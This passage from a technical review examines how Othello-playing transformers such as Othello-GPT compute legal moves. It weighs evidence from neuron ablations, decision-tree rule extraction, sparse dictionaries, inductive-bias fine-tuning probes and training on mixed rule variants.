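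The selection step doesn't separate exact checks from imperfect cues either. Neuron L1N421 fires far more often when a player captures down column 4 from A4 than at other times, so it could easily exceed the threshold for several flip rules even though its firing doesn't depend on who owns the discs.

### What the two results can support

L1N421 shows that Othello-GPT contains at least one fallible cue about ownership, but it is weak evidence of how common such cues are. The researcher picked C4 because it was the earliest case in the first test game where the network's estimate of who owned a disc nearly flipped between layers. This selection method favours squares where the early layers make poor guesses.

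L1N421 and the components that correct it could also be exact together, like the paired neurons in Geiger and colleagues' equality test. The corrections succeeded in all seven misfires, but seven games are too few to show whether they always succeed or only nearly always. Nobody has traced the correcting components, so it is unclear whether they check the missing condition or just add more evidence that is usually right.

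Maar's result has the opposite weakness. It covers a large set of rules but tests only one neuron-by-neuron scheme, so many other schemes remain possible. The negative result is evidence against the simplest version of an exact list, in which a few dedicated neurons handle each flip. It provides almost no evidence about whether groups of neurons, or neurons and attention heads together, compute flips exactly.

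Maar also examined where the information ends up. In the last layer, Maar replaced the residual stream entering the MLP with the stream from the end of layer 0 plus the output of the last layer's attention heads. This removed what layers 1 to 6 had written at that position, except for what those attention heads picked up. Over 1,024 games, the rate of illegal top choices rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%, or from about 4 to about 37 errors in roughly 60,000 positions. The F1 score for the predicted legal moves changed more, falling from 0.993 to 0.961.

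The middle layers can still affect the output, because the last attention heads take the complete stream from layer 6 as input, including everything the middle layers computed. When Maar removed other combinations of early and late layers at different stages of the game, performance did not hold up in the same way.

### Later attempts to trace flips

Later studies have examined many more components, though none has traced captures across the whole board. Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the squares it flipped. They found that neurons with short, rule-like descriptions were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves. Layers 0 to 4 appeared to build their representation of the board in a more distributed way.

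They also replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, starting from the first layers, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. This result is less informative for the early layers because the trees receive the true board as input, and those layers are supposed to compute the board themselves.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a 6-layer model that plays 6×6 Othello. Zhang replaced each layer's MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to do the same job with only a few features active at a time. The model's accuracy barely changed. Zhang then trained decision trees to predict when each feature was active from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, including which squares had just flipped and in which directions.

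| Layer | Features with F1 above 0.99 | Features with F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Near-perfect descriptions almost disappear in deeper layers, while fairly good ones remain common. In the last layer, most of the fairly good ones come from deep trees that a person could not easily follow. According to Zhang, most of the unexplained features in layer 4 seem to compute the directions and positions of flips, which is the part of the computation that matters most here. The low scores don't show that those features are fallible, because a feature could track an exact condition that isn't among the 700 facts. Zhang thinks a complete trace of the circuits is impossible for now because it would require interpretable features in every layer.

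Zhang confirmed that the model uses its move detectors, something the notes on L1N421 had not tested. In one game, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 features so that the network received the signal for a different latest move. The total probability the model gave to moves that were legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The probability of the one move that would have been legal only after the substituted move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

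Chawla and colleagues also studied flips, using their model of two games: Othello and a variant that flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The games differ only when a ray traps three or more discs, so finding the affected squares exactly requires information about the whole ray. The MLP in layer 4 wrote a strong signal (2.16 on average) on squares where the two games implied different owners and almost none elsewhere.

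The signal was not perfectly selective. Its reported rank correlation of 0.82 means that, about 91% of the time, a square on which the games disagreed had a stronger signal than one on which they agreed. Later components might correct this, and the study did not trace how the MLP computes the signal. That computation would be a good place to look for a check on complete rays, because a cue that ignores ownership, like L1N421, could not reliably identify the discs in the middle of a captured line.

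## Evidence from neurons that detect legal moves

Neuron L1N421 fires regardless of who owns the discs in its column. But in the later layers, where Othello-GPT computes the legal moves from the board, researchers have found hundreds of neurons that respond to complete capture rays, including who owns each disc, and are almost always accurate.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues treated every MLP neuron as a yes-or-no detector that is "on" when its activation passes a threshold. Using about 60,000 boards, they looked for neurons that were on whenever the board contained any of a particular set of ray patterns, such as C5-D5-E5 and C5-D5-E5-F5. All the patterns in a set had to start from the same empty square. Otherwise the search would have picked up neurons that are active at every move of every game, which trivially detect that some legal move exists.

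They scored each match with F1. Let $TP$ be the number of boards on which the neuron is on and one of its patterns is present, $FP$ the number on which it is on without any of them, and $FN$ the number on which it is off although one is present. Then

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The precision $P$ falls with false alarms and the recall $R$ with misses, so a high F1 requires few of either.

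Lin and colleagues found 610 of these pattern neurons with an F1 above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the 1,036 ray patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raises coverage to 90.6%.

### How close this comes to an exact list

The percentages understate the coverage, because 76 of the 1,036 patterns can never matter in play and even a perfect network could reach only 92.7%. If the percentages are shares of all 1,036 patterns, as Lin and colleagues' wording implies, 75.2% is 779 of the 960 usable patterns (81%) and 90.6% is 939 of them (98%).

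It is less clear that the checks are exact. An F1 score above 0.99 still allows about two errors for every 100 correct detections, and a score above 0.9 allows about 22. A detector with 22 errors is a fallible cue, so only the 75.2% figure supports an exact list.

A neuron can also get a high F1 score while failing on long rays. Suppose its set contains a common pattern that appears on 1,000 boards and a long one that appears on 10. If the neuron missed the long one every time but made no other errors, its F1 would still be 0.995. Lin and colleagues say a good detector also has high recall for each pattern separately, which would exclude this neuron, but ten boards are a small sample for measuring recall.

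Covering several patterns with one neuron does not in itself make a check approximate. A neuron takes a weighted sum and responds when the sum is high enough, and that is sufficient to test a whole direction exactly. Starting from an empty square $s$, let $u_k$ be $+1$ if the $k$-th square in some direction is mine, $0$ if it is theirs and $-1$ if it is empty. Consider

$$S=\sum_{k=2}^{7}\frac{u_k}{2^k},$$

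leaving out any squares beyond the edge of the board. Each weight is larger than all the later weights combined, so the sign of $S$ depends only on the first square after the adjacent one that isn't theirs. $S$ is positive exactly when that square is mine. If the neuron also subtracts a large amount when $s$ is occupied or the adjacent square isn't theirs, it responds exactly when $s$ is legal in that direction, whatever the length of the ray.

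A network could implement the whole legality rule with 304 such neurons, one for each direction with room for a capture from each playable square. But $S$ can be as small as 1/128 on a board where the move is legal, so a slight error in the network's representation of the board could flip the answer. Training may therefore favour spreading the check over several neurons.

### What happens without the pattern neurons

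To test whether the network uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues removed them and measured the change on boards that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised the probability of every other square by 0.03 points. A legal move typically has a probability of about one in seven, so the drop is roughly a tenth of that. The neurons therefore promote the moves whose rays they detect, but a single neuron contributes little.

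Pattern neurons in layer 7 had the opposite effect. They activate when a move is legal, but their output lowers that move's score. Removing one raised the probability of its move by 15 percentage points on average, which would double the probability of a typical legal move.

Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random games, where the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Adding up evidence from separate rays would instead favor moves that capture along more rays. If each capture ray added 5 points to a move's score, a move with two rays would get $e^5\approx148$ times the probability of a move with one. Under the capture rule, one ray is enough to make a move legal, so a second should make no difference. Neurons that lower high scores could bring these probabilities closer together, though nobody has tested whether the layer-7 neurons act more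 strongly on moves with several rays.

Such suppression would also make earlier neurons look less important than they are. If a researcher removes a neuron that promotes D6, the score for D6 is lower when it reaches layer 7, so layer 7 may suppress it less, which cancels part of the loss. Work on copy suppression that Nanda co-wrote describes a similar effect in language models. When the researchers removed a component that copied too confidently, the components that normally suppress its output had nothing left to suppress.

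### Move number and neighbouring discs

Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and give L0N18 as an example. They suggest that such neurons adjust the scores of moves that are more likely at certain stages. A corner, for instance, can't be legal in the first few moves and is more often legal late in the game.

If the network uses move number in this way, the cue is fallible, because after the first few moves the move number alone doesn't determine whether a corner is legal on a particular board. But Lin and colleagues did not test what the clock neurons do. The network also needs the move number for other purposes, such as working out which player made each move, and a clock neuron in layer 0 could serve one of those.

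A second possible cue comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the network's final output map to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This gives the scores the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. Lin and colleagues found that the scores of legal moves rise gradually from layer to layer. Empty squares that are next to a disc but are not legal moves tend to score higher than other illegal squares. The researchers suspect that the network uses a heuristic that favours any square with an occupied neighbour.

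Exact checks could produce the same result. An empty square next to an opposing disc meets part of the condition for a capture ray. Because neurons respond gradually to their weighted sums, a partly satisfied check might add a small positive score. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could remove the pattern neurons for such a square and see whether its extra score disappears.

### Turning neurons into logical rules

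Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that matched a list of patterns fixed in advance. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues used a program to find the conditions that activate each neuron. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the neuron's activation. The tree could use 320 facts about a position: whether each square was mine, theirs or empty, which square the last player took, and which squares had just flipped. They trained the trees on data from 6,000 games and limited each tree to four tests in a row.

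A tree for a neuron that detects captures from C5 towards F5 might first test whether C5 is empty, then whether D5 is theirs, then whether E5 is theirs. If E5 is theirs, the last test is whether F5 is mine. Otherwise, the last test is whether E5 is mine. The tree predicts a high activation if either of these last tests passes.

The program separates high from low predictions at the cut that leaves the least variation within the two groups. It then writes each route to a high prediction as an "and" of its tests, and joins the routes with "or":

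$$\begin{aligned}&(\text{C5 empty}\wedge\text{D5 theirs}\wedge\text{E5 mine})\\ \vee\ &(\text{C5 empty}\wedge\text{D5 theirs}\wedge\text{E5 theirs}\wedge\text{F5 mine}).\end{aligned}$$

The first line omits "E5 not theirs" because "E5 mine" already implies it. A researcher can enter a condition, such as "C1 empty, D2 theirs and E3 mine", and find the neurons whose formulas it satisfies.

Singh and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$. If $a$ is the neuron's activation in a position, $\hat a$ the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ the neuron's average activation, then

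$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(a-\hat a)^2}{\sum(a-\bar a)^2}.$$

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The trees fitted better than a linear model that gave each fact its own weight and added the results. This is what one would expect if many neurons respond to combinations of squares.

An $R^2$ of 0.7 leaves up to 30% of the variation unexplained, so it is far from showing an exact check. Lin and colleagues' F1 score compares a neuron's firing with the conditions that make a move legal, so a high score means that the firing nearly always matches legality. $R^2$ instead measures how well a decision tree predicts the neuron's activity, and the tree can do this perfectly even when that activity is a poor guide to legality. L1N421 would have a high $R^2$ because "A4 played, B4 and C4 occupied" describes its firing accurately, but its firing is still a fallible cue to whether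 a move is legal.

### What four tests cannot describe

A capture ray with $n$ trapped discs involves $n+2$ squares, and the tree needs a test for each.

| Trapped discs | Usable ray patterns | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | 3 |
| 2 | 228 | 4 |
| 3 | 180 | 5 |
| 4 | 132 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 7 |
| 6 | 36 | 8 |

A four-test tree therefore can't check all the conditions for 428 of the 960 usable patterns (45%). Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss neurons that depend on five or more conditions at once.

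A high $R^2$ doesn't show that a neuron ignores long rays, because these are rare and a tree can leave them out with little loss of fit. The tree may also skip a square in the middle of a ray if the other squares usually predict it. Its rule would then be fallible even if the neuron checked the whole ray. Some of the 1,135 layer-5 neurons below the 0.7 cutoff may detect long rays exactly, using rules too large for the tree to represent.

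### Replacing neurons with their trees

Singh and colleagues then replaced the neurons whose $R^2$ was above 0.7 with the trees' predictions. They worked through the layers starting from either the first or the last, leaving out layer 7, which they think mainly cleans up the output. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average values, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

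This is good evidence that the trees capture most of what those neurons contribute in layers 5 and 6. Giving the trees the true board is fair in these layers because the network's own representation of the board is almost complete by then. But the test left every poorly described neuron in place, including more than half of those in layer 5, and these neurons may handle the cases that the trees get wrong. Running the network on only the extracted rules would be a much harder test.

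### Removing the neurons for one ray

In a more targeted test, Singh and colleagues chose two rays for each of the 60 playable squares, one a diagonal towards the centre and the other along a row or column. Each ray trapped a single disc. They randomly made one ray the target and the other the control, and used the trees' formulas to find the neurons that respond to the target. From 500 games, they then took positions with the target ray but not the control, and positions with the control but not the target, and set these neurons to zero in both.

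If the neurons check only the target ray, removing them should make the model worse at predicting a move when it is legal through that ray, but not when it is legal through the control ray. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block, where the contrast was clearest.

| Effect on the move's square | Target ray present | Control ray present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score (before conversion to probability) | 1.85 | 0.68 |
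| Average fall in probability, percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Across all 60 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of target cases and 1.5% of control cases. Singh and colleagues think the neurons for the twelve squares around the centre overlap more in function.

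The tenfold ratio in the bottom row shows that the neurons are fairly specific to a ray, but not that the network depends on them to recognise it. That question also turns on the absolute effect, which is small. If these neurons were the only check for the ray, and no other ray made the move legal, the move's probability should fall to that of an illegal one. At the typical probabilities in Nanda's games, that is a fall from about one in seven to one in 60,000, or roughly 0.01% of the original value. Nearly every case should fall below the 1% line, but only 7.7% did, and in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The average fall in score, 1.85, is about a fifth of the gap of 9 between typical legal and illegal moves.

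Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of positions. Singh and colleagues excluded positions that also had the control ray, but their description doesn't mention excluding other rays that made the same move legal. A move with another capture ray should keep its probability even if the network uses a complete exact list. Weaker suppression in layer 7 could also hide some of the damage. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other, undiscovered prediction mechanisms. That is plausible, but repeating the test on boards where only the target ray makes the move legal would make the case much stronger.

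Singh and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if, in a position with n legal moves, the network's n top-rated moves were all legal. By that measure, the network was still 99.8% accurate in the target cases after the ablation, because a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one. The high accuracy in the tree-replacement test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the small change in the network's probabilities is better evidence.

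### Sparse dictionaries

All of these studies take single neurons as the unit, but a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and several neurons can share one function. Researchers use sparse dictionaries to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)\ge 0,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. A transcoder has the same form, but its features describe what an MLP does instead of what the stream contains.

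In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used Othello-GPT to test whether dictionary learning finds the features a person would expect. Their coverage score finds the single feature that best matches each fact of the form "this square holds this player's disc", then averages the F1 scores of those matches. Their reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from all the features that imply such a fact with at least 95% precision.

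| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features encode nearly the whole board, although few of them represent a single square. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search that found accurate single features for only 33 of the 192 possible square states. Features that detect ray patterns would produce this result. For example, a feature for C5-D5-E5 is active only when D5 is theirs, but it is inactive on most boards where D5 is theirs.

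This is not independent evidence for a list of ray patterns. Sparse training penalises active features, so it favours one feature for a common arrangement of discs over a separate feature for each disc. The dictionary may therefore contain arrangements even where the network stores squares separately. The type of dictionary also matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight types at similar sparsity and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. They also point out that the scoring program averages coverage over 192 facts but scores only 128 of them, which caps the result at 0.667. If the 0.52 above came from that calculation, it is equivalent to 0.78 on a scale that runs to 1.

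Features can also be mislabelled. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports features in layers 2 to 4 that detect stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. The results varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may respond to simpler arrangements at edges and corners. Their labelling rule also counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, without specifying colour. A white disc on A2 beside a black disc on A1 would therefore count as stable, even though Black can capture it by playing A3.

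### Why the last layers are harder to describe

In Zhang's transcoders for 6×6 Othello, the share of features that a tree describes almost perfectly falls from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. In the sparse autoencoders that Zhang trained on the residual stream, the share also falls, from 35.8% to 6.8%. This could suggest that the network moves from exact rules to vague heuristics as it gets closer to choosing moves.

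But some features may follow exact conditions that are missing from the 700 or so facts available to the trees. To estimate how often this happens, Zhang compared each tree with a random forest, which combines 100 trees. For 13.1% of the transcoder features and 20.0% of the autoencoder features, neither method reached an F1 of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the list lacks the facts needed to describe these features.

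This explains only the features below 0.9. In the last transcoder layer, about 69% of features score between 0.90 and 0.99, and an exact legality detector could easily be among them. As Zhang describes them, the facts include the number and spread of the legal moves but not whether a particular square is legal. A tree would have to work that out from individual squares, in several directions, using at most ten tests in a row. Adding to the list of facts the 316 ray patterns that can occur on a 6×6 board would show how much of the decline comes from this omission.

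The last layer seems to work differently, though. On average, 228 of its features are active at once, compared with 10 to 30 in the earlier layers. Zhang also looked for the smallest set of features that kept the model's accuracy at about 99.5%. In the last layer this took 800 features, of which only two had trees with an F1 above 0.99 and 494 had trees above 0.90. In the first layer it took 291 features, and about half had trees above 0.99. So the model needs hard-to-describe features in the last layer to maintain that accuracy.

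Zhang's interventions, all on a single game, also show that a feature's activity can be almost perfectly predictable while the feature still pushes the model towards an illegal move. A decision tree that combined earlier moves, the board and recent flips predicted when one second-layer feature would be active, with an F1 of 0.991. When Zhang switched that feature off at the third move, the probability of one illegal move fell from 19.6% to 6.2%, and the total probability on legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%.

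In another intervention, Zhang switched off nine features in the fifth layer that responded to an opposing disc on one square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. The probability of the moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. As in Singh and colleagues' test, switching off the features affected the expected moves but left much of the original prediction in place.

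### A list and something more

The evidence fits a model that judges whether moves are legal using an incomplete list of near-exact checks and a more distributed mechanism. If the model relied only on fallible cues, it would be unlikely to have 610 neurons that track complete ray patterns with so few errors. Each of these neurons covers a single square, so they don't look like parts of a shared routine, but Lin and colleagues' search would not have counted a neuron that covered several squares.

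Othello-GPT is also unlikely to rely only on an exact list of single-neuron checks. About 180 usable patterns have no detector in layers 4 to 6 with an F1 above 0.99, yet the model rarely misses a legal move. Those patterns could be so rare that missing them hardly matters, but the ablations point to additional mechanisms even for the shortest rays, which the list should cover best.

It is still unknown whether the distributed part is exact. A group of neurons could check a ray perfectly even if no single neuron in it passes Lin and colleagues' test. The group could instead add up rough evidence, such as neighbouring discs and the stage of the game.

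Most of these experiments remove neurons and measure what the network loses. A direct test of the list would keep the pattern neurons and set every other MLP neuron in layers 5 and 6 to its average. If the network still recognised moves that depend on a single ray, the pattern neurons would be enough for those moves. If it failed, a researcher could add the other neurons back in groups and see which rays the network could detect again. Lin and colleagues planned a more ambitious test, rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they discovered, but no one appears to have published either experiment.

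## Evidence from retraining on new tasks and on changed rules

Researchers can also train a network further on a new task and see what carries over from the old one. If an Othello model computes the state of the board, it should more easily learn other tasks that depend on the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test their Othello models in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and concluded that the models rely on heuristics rather than on the board.

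### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from limited examples in one way rather than another. To measure this, Vafa and colleagues give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled move lists. They then record the labels it predicts for other lists, and repeat this from the same starting model with 100 different data sets. They check whether the model gives the same label to move lists that lead to the same board, and whether it treats different boards separately. They don't score accuracy because no answer is correct for a board outside the examples.

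Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the move list $x$, and $m_D(x)$ the label the model predicts after fine-tuning on data set $D$. The two scores are averages over data sets and pairs of lists:

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects the board, and D-IB whether it distinguishes boards. Suppose a model gives these labels after four rounds of fine-tuning:

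| Round | C5, C6, D6 | D6, C6, C5 | C5, C6, E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lists in the first two columns lead to the same board, and their labels agree in three of four rounds, so R-IB is 0.75. The third list leads to a different board. Its labels match the first column's in two rounds and the second column's in three, so three of the eight comparisons are mismatches and D-IB is 0.375.

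Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner would give two different boards the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, the model above gets 0.5 for R-IB and 0.75 for D-IB. The test needs both scores because a model that always answers "1" gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

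### Results for Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested a 12-layer transformer, which is larger than Othello-GPT, and four networks that process moves one at a time and keep a running summary. After training on Othello games, all five rated a legal move highest at least 99% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned untrained networks in the same way.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
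|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. On the linear reading, the trained and untrained transformers both gave identical boards the same label about 85% of the time. The trained transformer gave different boards the same label about 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the untrained one and an ideal of 50%. In the other four networks, training raised R-IB and lowered D-IB.

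The scores depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.363 and its R-IB was 0.862. With 500 examples, its D-IB was 0.853 and its R-IB was 0.578.

### A model that only counts moves

A bigger problem is that, in ordinary games, two move lists that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could score well just by checking whether the moves match. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders and end in the same board. They took the position after every move, which gives 2,100 positions.

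But every move adds one disc, so equal boards always come after the same number of moves. A model that used only the number of moves, and picked one label for each number, would have a perfect R-IB of 1. If the test pairs were drawn evenly from the 2,100 positions, at least nine in ten pairs of different boards would also differ in their number of moves, so the model's D-IB would be at least 0.9. It would score higher than every network in the table on R-IB and all but two on D-IB without representing who owns any disc. An untrained transformer also receives a separate signal for each place in the list, which may partly explain why it does so well.

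A useful comparison would be a small network that is given the true board as input and trained on the same 100 examples. It would probably give similar labels to similar boards, including positions one move apart, which share most of their discs. Its D-IB might therefore fall well below 1 even though it receives the true board. Vafa and colleagues made this kind of comparison for planetary orbits, their main subject, but report none for Othello.

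### Tasks that really depend on the board

The same study contains contrary evidence. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. The table gives the transformer's accuracy.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
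|---|---|---|
| Majority of discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Balance between halves | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge discs | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on Othello improved accuracy on all three tasks in all five architectures, as one would expect if the networks had learned something reusable about the board.

Vafa and colleagues combine their two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), report that it correlates strongly with performance on these tasks, and conclude that models with better scores transfer better. However, they print the size of each correlation without its sign. Recalculating the correlations from their published figures for the ten networks gives the same sizes with a minus sign: about −0.48 for the majority task, −0.65 for the balance between halves and −0.96 for edge discs. This means that networks with better scores tended to do worse. The untrained RNN is an extreme case that accounts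 for much of this pattern, but the correlations stay negative without it.

So the probe's scores don't predict how well these networks learn new tasks about the board, and the transformer's low D-IB is poor evidence that it has no representation of the board to reuse.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained models instead group together boards that have the same legal moves. They split the D-IB score by whether the two different boards in each pair had identical legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves matched and 0.625 when they differed, so it was more likely to give two boards the same label when their legal moves matched. The other four networks also scored lower on pairs with matching moves.

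The gap seems real, but it can't explain the low D-IB. The overall score of 0.624 is a weighted average of 0.458 and 0.625, so pairs with identical legal moves made up at most about 1% of the total. Even if the transformer had told all of those pairs apart, its overall score would barely have changed. Nearly all the pairs of boards it confused had different legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, so a model that relied on general resemblance would show a gap too. Comparing pairs that differ in the same number of squares would help separate the effect of legal moves from that of general resemblance.

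Vafa and colleagues also took models trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, especially those from the Mamba models, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the true board. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next legal moves.

That is plausible, but late in a game, many discs sit in filled areas where changing their colour affects no legal move. Showing that the errors fall on the discs that matter less often than chance would require a comparison with the same number of errors placed at random. In Othello-GPT, at least, the missing detail is present somewhere in the network, since Garg and others could read about 99% of squares with a linear probe.

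### Would a model that uses the capture rule also merge boards?

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes a simpler test case, in which a frog moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it goes. With five pads, the frog can make any of the three calls from each of the middle three pads. A model that predicts the next call should therefore give the same output for those three pads, even though it has to keep track of the frog's position to predict later calls.

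In Othello, too, the ideal output is the same for any two boards with the same legal moves. The last layers compute that output from the board, and they can discard everything about the board except its legal moves without making the prediction worse, whether they use a shared routine, an exact list or fallible cues. If fine-tuning builds on the information that remains at the end of the network, we should expect the model to treat some different boards alike in all three cases.

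Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training doesn't force a transformer to store everything relevant to the future in its final vector at each move, because it can use attention to look up earlier moves whenever it needs them. To encourage this, they add a second training objective that trains the network to predict its next final vector from the current one and the next move.

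Merging boards that have the same legal moves also isn't a heuristic in the sense that matters here, because a model could compute the legal moves exactly and then discard the board. Vafa and colleagues are more cautious on this point in their conclusion than in their discussion of Othello. They suggest there that the models may use "coarsened state representations", which can still be exact.

Fine-tuning also changes the network, so the result depends on how the network learns as well as on what it computed before. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a very simple network that multiplies each input feature by two weights in turn. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 6, but if fine-tuning replaces the second weight and keeps the first, the two versions learn the new task differently.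 Fine-tuning may reuse the old features or largely ignore them, depending on the size of the initial weights and how they are divided between layers. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affect image classifiers and transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Two Othello models with identical legality checks could therefore get different scores on the inductive bias probe.

The published criticism of the probe study concerns its experiment on planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits, then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, and the force laws that fitted its predictions were nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the input format, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols with no built-in order. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous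 coordinates. Those given 100 earlier positions encoded the parameters of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). Those given only two positions encoded the forces almost perfectly. A network can therefore lack the description a physicist would prefer and still have another precise one. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, and no published reply seems to address the Othello results.

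### Training on two games at once

Chawla and colleagues changed the rules, training 8-layer transformers from scratch on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one other game, with 20 million games of each. One of these other games was the variant that flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear from the board. A third, Iago, keeps all of Othello's rules but scrambles which symbol stands for which square.

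The mixed models evidently represent the boards of both games in much the same way. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes on each game and used the directions from one game's probe to edit the board while the model was processing the other game. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits made with the second game's own probe. This held even for Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions were only moderately similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.67).

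Sharing a board between two games creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both but lead to different boards. In the mixture of Othello and the changed flipping rule, Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between games to three components. The MLP in layer 4, counting from one, strengthens a faint signal about which game is being played. One attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on, and that layer's MLP adds to it. The researchers then pushed these components towards one game or the other on move lists that were legal in both. Before this, 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in only one game was on Othello moves. Pushing towards Othello raised that share to 68%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 1%. Pushing a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

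Because these two games have the same legality test, the components that select which flips have happened don't show how the model checks for capture rays. It could use one set of ray checks for both boards. Othello and DelFlank have different legality tests, but the model separated those games earlier. Only about 19 in 20 million DelFlank games would still be legal Othello after ten moves, so the model almost never needed to track both possibilities. On longer move lists that were legal in both games, a probe was 99% accurate for the Othello board but only 67% accurate for the DelFlank board. Steering the model towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The study did not trace how the model tests legality in either game.

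The probe directions for Othello and Iago, the scrambled game, were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After Chawla and colleagues applied the rotation that best aligns the two sets, the similarity was 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even shuffled directions to 0.68, but that is still far below 0.98.

They also fitted a single rotation to the whole residual stream. They fed the model an ordinary Othello game, applied the rotation after one of the first seven layers, and let the remaining layers run. The model then predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's symbols almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its $\alpha$ score was −2.9, far worse than random guessing. The model had therefore organised the two games in the same way, by how the squares relate to one another in play rather than by their names.

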